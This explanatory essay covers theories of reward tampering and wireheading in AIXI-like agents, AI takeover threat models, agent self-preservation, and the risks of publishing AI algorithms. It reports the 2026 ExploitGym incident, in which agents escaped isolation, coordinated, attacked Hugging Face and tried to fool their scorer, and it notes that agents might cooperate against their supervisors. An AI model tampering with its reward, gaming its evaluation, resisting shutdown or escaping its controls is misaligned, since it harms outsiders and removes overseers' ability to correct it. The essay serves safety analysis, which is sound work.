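| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions of its next input | Makes its input predictable |
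| Knowledge-seeking | Evidence that rules out possible worlds | Mostly leaves the box alone |

The reward-maximising agent doesn't need to be sure that the box exists. Suppose it gives the box a probability of p and expects an average reward of r per step if the box exists but goes unused. Using the box then has an expected reward of at least p per step. The agent can expect at most pr + (1 − p) without using it, even if it would get the full reward of 1 per step in worlds without a box. It therefore starts using the box by the time p exceeds 1/(2 − r). This threshold is two thirds if honest work brings 0.5 per step, and about 91% if it brings 0.9.

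The knowledge-seeking agent gains nothing by sending itself inputs it has already chosen. Ring and Orseau conclude that it may be the best design for a general AI, though its objective would not protect people from its experiments.

An agent that has fixed its reward at 1 has nothing left to gain, but it can lose that reward if the environment can change its code. In the simplest case that Ring and Orseau consider, the only alternative to the agent's program is a simpleton that always sets the box to output zero. The agent then receives a reward of 1 exactly as long as its code is intact, so maximising reward and preserving its code become the same task. It can also still watch for threats, because it has replaced only the reward and left its other observations unchanged. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to overwrite their observations, so they can no longer see threats.

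Ring and Orseau call these results "statements" and support them with "arguments" because most are not formally proved. The equivalence with a survival agent holds in their special case, and they argue that it applies more widely.

### From ambiguous evidence to control of the reward

Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has already explored enough to suspect that the box exists. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) argues that a capable agent would have a reason to look for one. In *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, an episode of the podcast Hear This Idea, Cohen illustrates the argument with a magic box that displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. A camera reads the number, and a computer passes it to the agent as its reward.

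The agent has to learn what its reward depends on. The reward might equal the number on the box or the number the camera records. These two hypotheses make the same predictions until something comes between the box and the camera.

The agent can test these hypotheses by holding a sheet of paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera. In this set-up its reward then becomes 1, because the reward arrives through the camera, so the first hypothesis is wrong. Cohen and colleagues point out that no observation can refute the hypothesis that sending the reward is itself what counts.

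Suppose the agent earns 0.6 a step by improving the world and assigns a 10% probability to the camera hypothesis. The test earns nothing for one step if the hypothesis is wrong and leads to a reward of 1 at every step if it is right. Over h steps, the expected total reward is 0.64h − 0.54 if the agent tests first and 0.6h if it never tests, so the test is worthwhile if at least 14 steps remain. At a probability of 1% the threshold is 149 steps, and at one in a million it is about 1.5 million.

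Cohen counts six assumptions behind the argument. In outline, they are:

1. The agent forms hypotheses about its environment at least as well as a person does.
2. It understands the costs and benefits of learning, and acts on that understanding.
3. It has no strong built-in bias towards the hypothesis its designers intended.
4. The test costs little under either hypothesis.
5. If no theoretical argument rules something out, an agent with a rich enough choice of actions can probably do it.
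6. A sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat a less capable one at any game that it is possible to win.

Under the first four assumptions, the agent runs the test and discovers that it can control its reward. The fifth implies that there is probably some way to keep that control, and the sixth that people would probably fail to stop the agent. Covering the camera with paper once is not enough, because someone could take the paper away. An agent that is 99% sure of keeping its reward can still try to become 99.9% sure, so it always has a use for more energy and equipment. According to a University of Oxford summary, such an agent would outcompete people for energy and leave them none for growing food.

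In *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, Cohen gives a probability for each assumption and puts the overall risk of such a catastrophe above 35%. These figures are one researcher's judgement, and the fifth and sixth assumptions are hard to test before such an agent exists. Critics most often reject the premise that the agent chooses its actions to maximise the reward it predicts, which is part of the description of the agent and comes before all six assumptions.

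### Changing what the agent maximises

Cohen and colleagues discuss several ways to avoid the problem but have concerns about each. One is myopia, or giving the agent a short horizon. In the example above, an agent that looks 13 steps ahead would never make the test, but it also couldn't plan a project that takes longer. Another is imitation learning, where the system copies what people do instead of searching for whatever brings the most reward.

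Everitt, Kumar and Hutter, in *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, describe a different approach, in which the agent evaluates every possible future with its current reward function. Rewriting the function to give 1 for everything then looks useless to the agent, because the current function gives no credit for the inflated scores.

The agent could still feed false inputs to an intact reward function, as with the sheet of paper. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) therefore also considers rewards that depend on the agent's beliefs about the world instead of its raw inputs. An agent that knows it has covered the camera would then gain nothing from covering it.

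*Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* makes a similar proposal in reply to Ring and Orseau. It acknowledges that the agent needs an accurate model of the world, but argues that an agent without one would have simpler problems, such as mistaking a pistol for a hair dryer. All these designs depart from AIXI's formula, and someone still has to specify which facts about the world deserve a high reward.

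The chemistry developer from the first section can't remove this problem by filtering the training data. A system rewarded for the yield an instrument reports could learn that contaminating the sample raises the reading, which requires knowledge of chemistry but not of people. To keep up the deception after a technician becomes suspicious, the system would have to predict what the technician would do, and the filter still helps prevent that.

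### What AIXI cannot represent about itself

AIXI cannot consider a world that contains it, because no program can act as it does. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) compares AIXI to someone playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but doesn't think the game is simulating them. AIXI assumes that nothing in its environment can change how it chooses actions.

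Suppose AIXI could run on a laboratory computer and control a robot arm. It could learn that cutting a particular cable would stop its reward, because a computable world can contain a cable that carries reward. But it has no hypothesis in which overheating its processor makes it reason badly, because its formula assumes that it will choose the best action at every later step. At best, it could represent the damage as a change in the world that stops its actions from having their usual effects.

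This blind spot makes AIXI a danger to itself but does little to prevent reward tampering. The camera, the cable and the people who might repair them are outside the agent, so AIXI can model them.

### How the agent treats its own death

AIXI can represent its own death indirectly. Some programs in its sum stop responding, so the probabilities it gives to the possible next percepts can add up to less than 1. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) interprets the shortfall as the agent's estimate of its chance of dying. If the probabilities add up to 0.97, the estimated chance is 3%. The paper defines death as receiving no more percepts and taking no more actions.

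"Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence" proves that the agent values death exactly as it would value a state that gives a reward of 0 forever. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no outcome is worse than death, and an agent that knows its environment avoids any action that would certainly kill it. If the designer subtracts 1 from every reward, the rewards lie between -1 and 0, so death becomes the best possible outcome and the same agent seeks it. Subtracting a constant normally doesn't change what such an agent does, but it does here because the value of death stays at 0 while the value of everything else falls.

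Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest using negative rewards as a safeguard, so that an agent would destroy itself once it became competent enough, instead of improving itself further. They admit that a suicidal agent would be dangerous too, and that giving it a safe way to destroy itself is a significant design problem.

An agent that doesn't know its environment can't learn from its own death. Suppose AIXI considers two worlds that are identical except that one has a 10% chance of killing it at each step. After it survives 50 steps, the odds it gives the safe world over the risky one are about 190 times what they were at the start. AIXI becomes more confident that it is safe as it survives more danger, even if it has only been lucky. If it never goes near a cliff, it doesn't become falsely confident that jumping is safe, because a world where jumping is safe and one where jumping is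 deadly predict the same percepts for an agent that stays away.

The analysis depends on reading the shortfall as a chance of death. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* reports no known strong argument that the shortfall tends to match the chance of death, and offers another reading in which it represents ignorance about what comes next. So it is unclear whether AIXI would protect itself for the reason Martin and colleagues give. The argument from reward tampering doesn't depend on reading the shortfall as a chance of death, because an agent that expects to lose reward when people interfere already has a reason to stop them.

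### Putting the agent inside its world

*Embedded Agency* (2019) contrasts agents like AIXI with embedded agents, which are made of the same pieces as the world around them. An embedded agent has to reason about itself, and subsystems it creates within itself may threaten it if they pursue other goals.

The most direct repair is to let AIXI predict its own actions along with its percepts, using one universal prior for both. Wyeth and Hutter call the result Joint AIXI and show that it can fail in a simple environment, where the agent chooses 0 or 1 and receives the same number as its reward. For some incomputable sequences of actions, the prior's predictions never converge to the rule that the reward equals the action.

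They also found that rescaling the agent's predictions so that the probabilities add up to 1 partly fixes the problem. Whatever actions it takes, the agent then eventually learns any deterministic environment that never stops responding. Whether this extends to environments with randomness is an open problem. The negative result may also matter less than it seems, because it assumes that an adversary picks the actions. Joint AIXI picks its own, and nobody knows whether it would ever choose a sequence of actions that misleads it.

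Wyeth and Hutter prefer an older solution, reflective AIXI, which uses the same reflective oracles as the guarantees for Self-AIXI. The worlds it considers can contain agents like itself, and a program can approximate its behaviour with guesses that improve over time. Its serious limitation is that it still assumes unlimited computing power, so it isn't clear what it implies about an agent that improves its own code.

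*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* applies self-prediction to groups of agents. Suppose two agents each choose whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 3, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. An agent that treats the other's choice as fixed always does better by defecting. An agent that predicts its own actions can treat its choice as evidence about what a similar agent will do. With these payoffs, it cooperates if it thinks the probability that the other agent will make the same choice is above 5/7, or about 71%. Two identical copies of this agent would therefore cooperate without communicating.

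The universal prior favors this reasoning because a world with two similar agents has a shorter program than a world with two unrelated ones. The paper presents this as a new way for agents to cooperate. The same reasoning could also help copies of a system cooperate against the people supervising them, a risk that single-agent theories leave out.

### Whether trained systems pursue reward

AIXI pursues reward by definition, but most trained networks contain no instruction to do so. In 2022 the alignment researcher Alex Turner argued that reward helps train these networks but need not be what they pursue. When an action leads to reward, training adjusts the weights to make similar actions more likely. A robot that earns reward for putting rubbish in a bin might come to pursue clean floors, full bins or its supervisor's approval, and might never represent the reward itself.

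Turner's objection applies to intelligent agents too. A person can know that a drug would feel better than anything else in their life and still refuse it because they foresee that it would change what they care about. A capable agent could likewise work out that covering the camera would raise its reward and still have no interest in doing so.

The objection is much weaker for systems such as MuZero and AIQI, which explicitly choose actions for their predicted reward. Cohen and colleagues also extend their argument beyond reward to any planner that learns its goal from observations, so replacing rewards with written feedback wouldn't necessarily remove the ambiguity.

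Training may also produce reward seeking in networks that start without it. If a network sometimes tampers with its score during training and gets away with it, training strengthens whatever led to the tampering. A trained system's goals therefore depend on its training history, and researchers have to study its behaviour to find out what they are.

### OpenAI's agents and the scorer

The largest documented case occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each agent had to break into a program through a specified weakness and retrieve a hidden string, called a flag, as proof. Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

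The evaluation group METR investigated the agents' motives with help from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that the agents soon found a way to work out their flags without breaking into anything. But they believed that an automated scorer would check how they had obtained their flags and reject any obtained improperly. METR concludes that the agents seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal answers.

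This closely resembles the ambiguity that Cohen and colleagues describe. A passing score was supposed to show that the agent had carried out the break-in. On the impossible tasks, the agents couldn't break in, so they tried to get the score without doing so. At least 20% of the agents whose records METR studied showed clear interest in tampering with those records, and in the cases METR saw, they aimed to fool the scorer, not people. The agents also recognised that attacking Hugging Face was unethical and outside their task, but still joined in.

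The case doesn't show that the agents valued reward for its own sake. A habit of getting tests to pass would produce much the same behaviour, and training on automatically scored tasks could easily instil that habit. METR's investigation can't distinguish the two explanations because it didn't cover how the behaviour arose in training.

Some of the behaviour is also hard to explain as each agent maximising its own score. Agents ran experiments that could ruin their own attempts to produce information for the group. Those that had already seen a flag expected the scorer to disqualify them, so they may have thought they had nothing to lose, but this doesn't explain why they took the trouble to help. METR attributes the cooperation partly to a general inclination to help other agents. The case doesn't test the theory of cooperation among similar agents, because these agents could talk to each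 other and organise their work.

The agents were not optimal planners either. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never switched on the check they were trying to defeat, so the agents could simply have submitted the flags they had worked out.

The evidence has other limits. According to Redwood Research, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for only about 5% of the activity. The main model was an internal one that OpenAI describes as highly persistent, so the findings may not apply to other systems. METR relied heavily on AI agents to read the records, and says the agents were often unreliable. OpenAI also agreed to the scope of the investigation and could remove non-public information from the report. The case is still strong evidence that trained systems can put enormous effort into influencing how they are scored, and can harm outsiders in the process.

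### The same objective in Pacman

MC-AIXI has the same form of objective as AIXI, but it harms nobody when it plays Pacman. Several of Cohen and colleagues' assumptions fail there. The agent's short-memory models can't describe the computer that calculates its reward, and its moves affect nothing outside the game. It also looks only four steps ahead, whereas the test in the camera example was worthwhile only with at least 14 steps left.

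The comparison changes several parts of the agent at once, so it can't show which matters most. It does show that maximising reward is not enough to make an agent dangerous. OpenAI's agents show that a system can do harm without being programmed with AIXI's formula. They had detailed knowledge of software, a way out of their isolation and hundreds of other agents to work with.

The formula implies that a successful agent would try to control its reward and anything that threatens it. How far the agent gets depends on its model of the world, the actions available to it and how well it can search among them.

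## Whether knowledge of the algorithm is itself dangerous

Publishing AIXI's formula gave nobody a powerful agent, because nobody can run it. Publishing a general learning algorithm that people could run might give them one. Researchers disagree about whether such an algorithm would be short, and about how much anyone would gain by knowing it.

The best-known exchange on this was a blog debate in late 2008 between Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts. They were arguing about whether one AI project could suddenly outgrow everyone else, but their positions also bear on publication. Leaking a few design insights could be disastrous if those insights separate a weak system from a powerful one, but a leaked design is worth much less if most of a system's power comes from knowledge that many people took years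 to build up.

### Yudkowsky's case for the algorithm

Yudkowsky argued that people underrate the brain's algorithms because they can't observe them. We notice what we know about gravity or bridges, but not the circuitry that lets us know it. To show what happens when the circuitry changes, he compared people with chimpanzees. A chimpanzee's brain has about a quarter of the volume of ours and a similar overall structure, and the two species share about 95% of their DNA. Yet nobody can explain to a chimpanzee that Paris is the capital of France, and four chimpanzees together don't have the intelligence of one human.

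Yudkowsky also argued that better brains had not become increasingly hard to evolve. *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long to evolve from *Homo erectus* as *erectus* took to evolve from *Homo habilis*. He saw no reason to think that the brain's software was near its limit. Its hardware clearly isn't, since neurons run at less than a millionth of the speed of transistors. An ordinary processor can perform about 10^15 sequential operations in a week.

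An AI that could redesign its own algorithms would add a feedback loop, though Yudkowsky accepted that the improvements might taper off. For example, a compiler, which translates programs into fast machine code, can make itself faster by translating its own code, but only once. If each improvement leads to 0.9 further improvements on average, the first produces a series of about ten in total. If each leads to 1.1, the series never ends, and the round 50 steps after the first is about 117 times as large.

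The method of self-improvement could be the same in both cases. The outcome depends on whether the system is already good enough to find the next improvement. So even on Yudkowsky's account, publishing such a method would do little for a system too weak to use it.

### Hanson's case for accumulated content

Hanson thought that architecture mattered less than content. By architecture he meant a system's most important and least modular features, and by content the many small parts that its builders can add separately. He defended Cyc, a project in which Douglas Lenat and his colleagues wrote down common-sense knowledge by hand. Lenat had earlier built Eurisko, a program that could revise some of its own rules for making discoveries, and had concluded from it that AI systems learn slowly mainly because they know so little.

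Hanson's example was Douglas Engelbart, who invented the computer mouse. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. By 1968 the team could demonstrate video conferencing and linked documents. Engelbart had the key ideas years before almost anyone else, but he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and his team never came close to dominating anything. Hanson doubted that a glimpse of modern software would have helped him much, because useful tools also need thousands of small insights from a large community.

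He also calculated that twenty deep insights, each doubling a system's effectiveness, would multiply it by about a million, which he considered nowhere near enough for one project to take over the world. He saw little evidence that even that many remained to be found. If systems improve mostly by accumulating content, and developers share standards and parts, the whole industry may grow quickly without any project getting far ahead.

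Yudkowsky objected that Cyc contained almost no real knowledge. He proposed replacing every English word in a system with a meaningless symbol and checking what the system could still do. The chess program Deep Blue would play as before, but he thought Cyc would be left with little beyond simple mathematics. Hanson replied that the same replacement would ruin a person's ability to hold a conversation.

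Hanson and Yudkowsky agreed that Cyc was not dangerous, but for different reasons. Hanson found it hard to see how a system that only drew conclusions and asked questions could be very dangerous, however much it knew. Yudkowsky said he would not fear Cyc's design even with a million programmers and a computer the size of the Moon.

### How the debate looks after language models

Cyc did not lead to general AI. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later assessment of the debate, lists Yudkowsky's low opinion of Cyc among the predictions that few new readers would dispute. Hanson had dismissed as "pure fantasy" the idea that feeding raw data into the right mathematical architecture could create human-level intelligence. That idea looks much less far-fetched now that developers train general-purpose systems with a few hundred lines of core method and an enormous amount of text.

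But the training text already contains much of humanity's accumulated knowledge. Hanson said in the same exchange that developers would have to find a way to inherit large parts of humanity's accumulated content, and training on books, code and web pages does that. He was largely right that a system would need a great deal of knowledge, though wrong about writing it down by hand.

Yudkowsky was right that a system needs a powerful way to learn, but less right about how people would find one. He rejected neural networks and criticised the hope of building AI without understanding intelligence, although he accepted that some such methods would eventually work. Developers have since made rapid progress with networks whose inner workings they understand poorly. Current systems show that a fairly simple algorithm can achieve a lot with enough data and compute, but he may still be right that a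 much better one exists.

### What the size of the genome proves

The human genome is the main evidence that a general learner could be compact. It has about three billion letters of four kinds, so it can hold at most six billion bits, or 750 megabytes. The brain has roughly 100 trillion connections among 86 billion neurons. Specifying the neuron at the far end of each connection would take about 36 bits per connection, or 3.6 × 10^15 bits in total, which is 600,000 times what the genome can hold. The genome is too small to list the connections individually, so it has to contain rules for growing a brain, and experience has to determine much of the rest.

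The limit of 750 megabytes is generous, because the genome also encodes the rest of the body. The 5% that differs between people and chimpanzees amounts to about 38 megabytes, and much of that has nothing to do with intelligence. Trained networks are far larger. The 70-billion-weight network in the compression tests described earlier takes up 140 gigabytes, nearly 190 times the size of the whole genome.

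An upper limit of 750 megabytes doesn't show that the algorithm is short enough to fit in a research paper. At 40 characters a line, a program of that size would have almost 19 million lines. The genome argument is compatible with a one-page learning algorithm, but also with one too long for any one person to read. It also leaves out any information that a growing brain gets from the cell and the womb.

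Genes may mainly specify a general method of learning, with knowledge then coming from experience. Or they may hold a compressed form of information about the world accumulated through evolution, by producing brains that expect certain patterns from the start. For example, a newborn foal can walk within hours, which leaves it little time to learn how.

Hanson took the second view in the debate. He thought babies inherit a lot of information about which patterns to expect and attend to, and he counted this information as content. Yudkowsky agreed that an AI would need some starting assumptions, but expected it to need far fewer than Hanson did. If Hanson is right, someone who copied only the brain's learning rule would get a much weaker learner than a child.

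Deaf children in Nicaragua developed a new sign language with its own grammar, although nobody had taught them one. They clearly did more than imitate what they observed, but the case doesn't show whether they relied on a powerful general method or on inherited expectations about language.

A compact result can also be very hard to find. Evolution's search took hundreds of millions of years, and Yudkowsky himself suggested that repeating it might require a computer the size of the Moon.

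### Byrnes's compact learner

Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain in the hope of making future AI safe, made a forceful case in 2025 for the algorithm as the source of danger. He believes that language models will never found a company and grow it to a billion dollars in yearly revenue without human help. Groups of people can do such things with brains that evolved for life on the savannah, so he infers that the brain uses a fairly simple learning method that language models lack.

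Byrnes's main evidence is the cortex, the brain's outer layer. It consists of about 100 million similar units, each with roughly six layers of cells. He thinks they all run more or less the same learning algorithm and start with random settings. Neuroscientists have proposed dozens of theories about what the layers do, but none has led to a simulation that can do what the cortex does.

He guesses that a system using this algorithm could learn from scratch on something like a single gaming graphics card, with less than a thousandth of the compute that developers used for language models in 2022. A thousandth of the roughly 2 × 10^25 operations used to train GPT-4 is 2 × 10^22. Running that many on a machine with eight H100 chips would take about 72 days and cost about $42,000 at the rental price used earlier. Tens of thousands of groups around the world could afford that.

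Byrnes also expects very little warning. Once such a system does anything impressive, he thinks it would take at most about 30 person-years of further research, over no more than two years, to build one that far exceeds people in almost every field. A language model learns human skills quickly by imitating human text, but may struggle to go beyond them. A system that learns from scratch, as AlphaZero did in chess, doesn't have this limit, because whatever gets it to human level should also take it further.

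On this view, publishing the algorithm would be extremely dangerous. Byrnes thinks the algorithm will probably come from researchers who experiment with small models and post their papers and code online, long before most people consider their work important.

Byrnes argues that such an algorithm could have gone undiscovered despite its value. He concedes that sudden breakthroughs in potentially lucrative technologies are rare, but nobody put wheels on suitcases for a long time, and some elegant mathematical proofs took generations to find. High computing costs may also have delayed the discovery. By one rough estimate, a human brain performs the equivalent of 3 × 10^23 operations in a lifetime, and computing on that scale has only recently become cheap enough for many groups to experiment with.

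Another objection is that data and compute now seem to matter more than design, since researchers have built several quite different neural networks that perform about as well as transformers but not much better. Byrnes's supporters can reply that these networks all learn from text in a similar way, so they may share a limit that a different approach would avoid.

Byrnes's estimate of one graphics card is especially doubtful. Storing one byte for each of the brain's 100 trillion connections would take 100 terabytes, the combined memory of about 3,000 gaming cards with 32 gigabytes each. An artificial system might need far fewer stored numbers, but the estimate depends on contested opinions about what the brain computes.

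Intelligence may not have a simple core. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson suggests that even the intelligence of insects consists largely of doing many small things reliably in complicated surroundings. If so, an AI based on the brain would need many separate mechanisms, and publishing a single insight would matter less.

Byrnes estimates that more than 95% of the people working on AI safety and governance expect language models to lead continuously to superintelligence. He expects his alternative to arrive in roughly 5 to 25 years. Nobody has built the kind of system he describes, so his figures for compute and research time are guesses. They are still worth taking seriously, because the evidence from language models is about a different kind of algorithm.

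### What AIXI's harmless record proves

It is tempting to conclude from AIXI's harmless record that publishing any algorithm for intelligence is safe. Bayes' rule shows why this doesn't follow.

Nobody has built a powerful agent from AIXI's formula in the past 26 years. If the formula were enough, someone very probably would have, so it is very unlikely to be enough. But this record is not evidence about whether publishing a feasible general algorithm would be dangerous or harmless. AIXI isn't feasible, so we would expect its publication to lead to nothing in either case.

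Researchers' failure to find a short, feasible version of the algorithm in 26 years is some evidence against there being one that is easy to find. Suppose they would have a 10% chance of finding it each year if it existed. They would then have only about a 6% chance of failing for 26 years, so their failure would reduce the odds that it exists by a factor of about 15. If the chance of success were only 2% a year, they would have a 59% chance of failing for that long, and the odds would fall by a factor of only about 1.7.

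An algorithm can look harmless for decades simply because nobody can afford to try it properly, so years when compute was expensive should count for less as evidence that it is safe. Schmidhuber published his first algorithms for self-improving programs in 1987, when, by his estimate, compute cost about 100 million times as much as it does today. An experiment that now costs $1,000 would have cost $100 billion. He argues that cheaper computing has made this kind of software practical.

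The transformer is a better test than AIXI of whether publishing an algorithm is dangerous, because people can run it. Researchers at Google described it in a public paper in 2017. Someone with only a laptop gained little from the paper, but companies with large budgets used the design to build today's leading language models. Genewein and colleagues mention that AI recently found nearly a thousand flaws in Linux that would let users gain powers they shouldn't have, and drafted repairs for them. The same skill would also help an attacker.

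Publishing a feasible algorithm can contribute to dangerous capabilities, even if it produces none by itself. It is harder to judge how much the 2017 paper contributed, because other researchers might have found a similar design within a few years, and the companies still had to collect the text and pay for the chips.

### What a leak adds to what people already have

Trained weights give their holder the combined result of an algorithm, training data and compute. A human expert needs years to pass on what they know, but Genewein and colleagues point out that a perfect copy of an AI system includes everything it has learned. A gigabit-per-second connection could transfer the 140-gigabyte network mentioned above in about 19 minutes. Training it took about 6 × 10^23 operations, which would take a rented machine with eight H100 chips nearly six years.

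The risk of theft is a strong reason to treat weights as more dangerous than the algorithm that produced them. A thief who has the weights doesn't need to understand the training method or repeat it, and the owner can't take the knowledge back. But the thief still needs chips to run the system, and the stolen weights may soon fall behind newer models.

Compute remains scarce even after everything else has leaked. Copying a paper or a file costs almost nothing, but someone has to manufacture every chip, and only a few companies can make the most advanced ones. Large data centres are also hard to hide. A government can't make people forget an algorithm, but it can withhold chips from a developer who already has it.

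This advantage shrinks as the necessary compute gets cheaper. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute, which includes gains from better algorithms, is growing about tenfold a year. If that continued for ten years, developers could run ten billion copies of a system for every one they can run today.

The danger of releasing any one ingredient depends on what its recipients already have:

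| What becomes public | Who gains most | What they still need |
|---|---|---|
| AIXI's formula | Theorists | A feasible replacement for nearly all of it |
| An efficient way to train large networks | Developers with many chips and good data | A large training run |
| The weights of a capable model | Anyone with enough chips to run it | Tools and access suited to their purpose |
| The compact learner that Byrnes expects | Tens of thousands of small groups | A few chips, and experience to learn from |

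A developer who already has chips and data may lack only a better algorithm, in which case publishing one would supply the last missing ingredient. A small criminal group is more likely to lack trained weights. Even if all the ingredients are necessary, which one is dangerous therefore depends on what each actor lacks.

### Length, compute and experience

A very short algorithm would be hard to keep secret, because it would be easy to remember or leak and other people might discover it themselves. Solomonoff and Kolmogorov, for example, independently reached similar ideas within about four years of each other. Secrecy might therefore delay the spread of a short algorithm by only a few years, but that could still be valuable if researchers used the time to make the algorithm safe.

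A long algorithm, such as the learning rule that Google DeepMind's search discovered, would be easier to guard, because other people would need a copy of the file.

Opinions differ enormously about how much compute a dangerous system would need. Byrnes's figure of 2 × 10^22 operations is 25,000 times smaller than Epoch AI's estimate for training Grok 4. If the smaller figure is closer to the truth, the algorithm is nearly all that a small group lacks to build a powerful system. If the larger figure is closer, a published algorithm helps only a few rich organisations until compute becomes cheaper.

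The estimate based on a human lifetime doesn't settle the question. It leaves out the evolutionary search that produced the brain, so it may be far too low for anyone who doesn't know the brain's algorithm. It may also be too high, since evolution need not have found the most efficient design.

Even an efficient learner needs data, and experiments that nobody can simulate accurately have to run at the speed of the physical world. Genewein and colleagues list this among the limits on any superintelligence. Yudkowsky's comparison of neurons and transistors suggests that an AI might think a million times as fast as a person. For such an AI, waiting a day for a chemical reaction would be like a person waiting 2,700 years.

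But much useful knowledge is already written down. Byrnes imagines a system that has never encountered cryptocurrency, spends a day reading about it and experimenting with the code, and ends up knowing more than any human expert. It would do this without a new training run or specially collected data.

If a chemistry system could learn that quickly, the developer would have to control its access to information and messages for as long as it runs, as well as filter its training data.

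### What institutions restrict

Current laws on general-purpose AI rely heavily on compute thresholds. Under the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, and its developer must assess and reduce the risks. A 2025 California law requires developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to disclose safety information. Neither threshold prevents anyone from publishing a training method.

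These thresholds make sense for systems that need very large training runs. They would miss the system Byrnes describes, whose training would use 500 times less compute than the European threshold and 5,000 times less than the Californian one. Any fixed threshold also becomes less effective as algorithms improve.

Companies mostly decide for themselves who can have their weights. OpenAI and Anthropic let customers use their leading models over the internet but keep the weights on servers they control, so they can refuse a request or block a user. Meta and several Chinese companies have released the weights of some of their models and can't withdraw them. Keeping weights private doesn't stop a rival who can train a similar system independently.

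Restrictions on ideas are much rarer. In 2018 MIRI, the institute Yudkowsky co-founded, announced that it would keep most of its new research private unless it had a specific reason to release it. If insights about AI are as powerful as Yudkowsky thinks, secrecy is reasonable, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether the insights exist. Hanson raised this problem in 2008, when he asked why Yudkowsky couldn't share whatever insights made him so confident.

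MIRI's policy applied only to its own work. In 2025 it published a draft international agreement that would also restrict some AI research by others. Enforcing those restrictions would be much harder than counting chips, because officials would have to judge which papers were dangerous. A paper about a small experimental model may look unimportant until someone builds on it.

The United States once tried to use export rules to control encryption algorithms. Byrnes notes that the algorithms spread anyway and that courts found the restrictions unconstitutional. He thinks governments are so unlikely to control research on small AI models that the idea is hardly worth discussing, even though he considers that research the most dangerous kind.

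Byrnes thinks delay is more likely if the first group to find the algorithm keeps it secret and is well ahead of everyone else. The group could then use its lead to test the system in small steps. He expects this to gain months at best, and he doubts that a group in that position would choose to wait.
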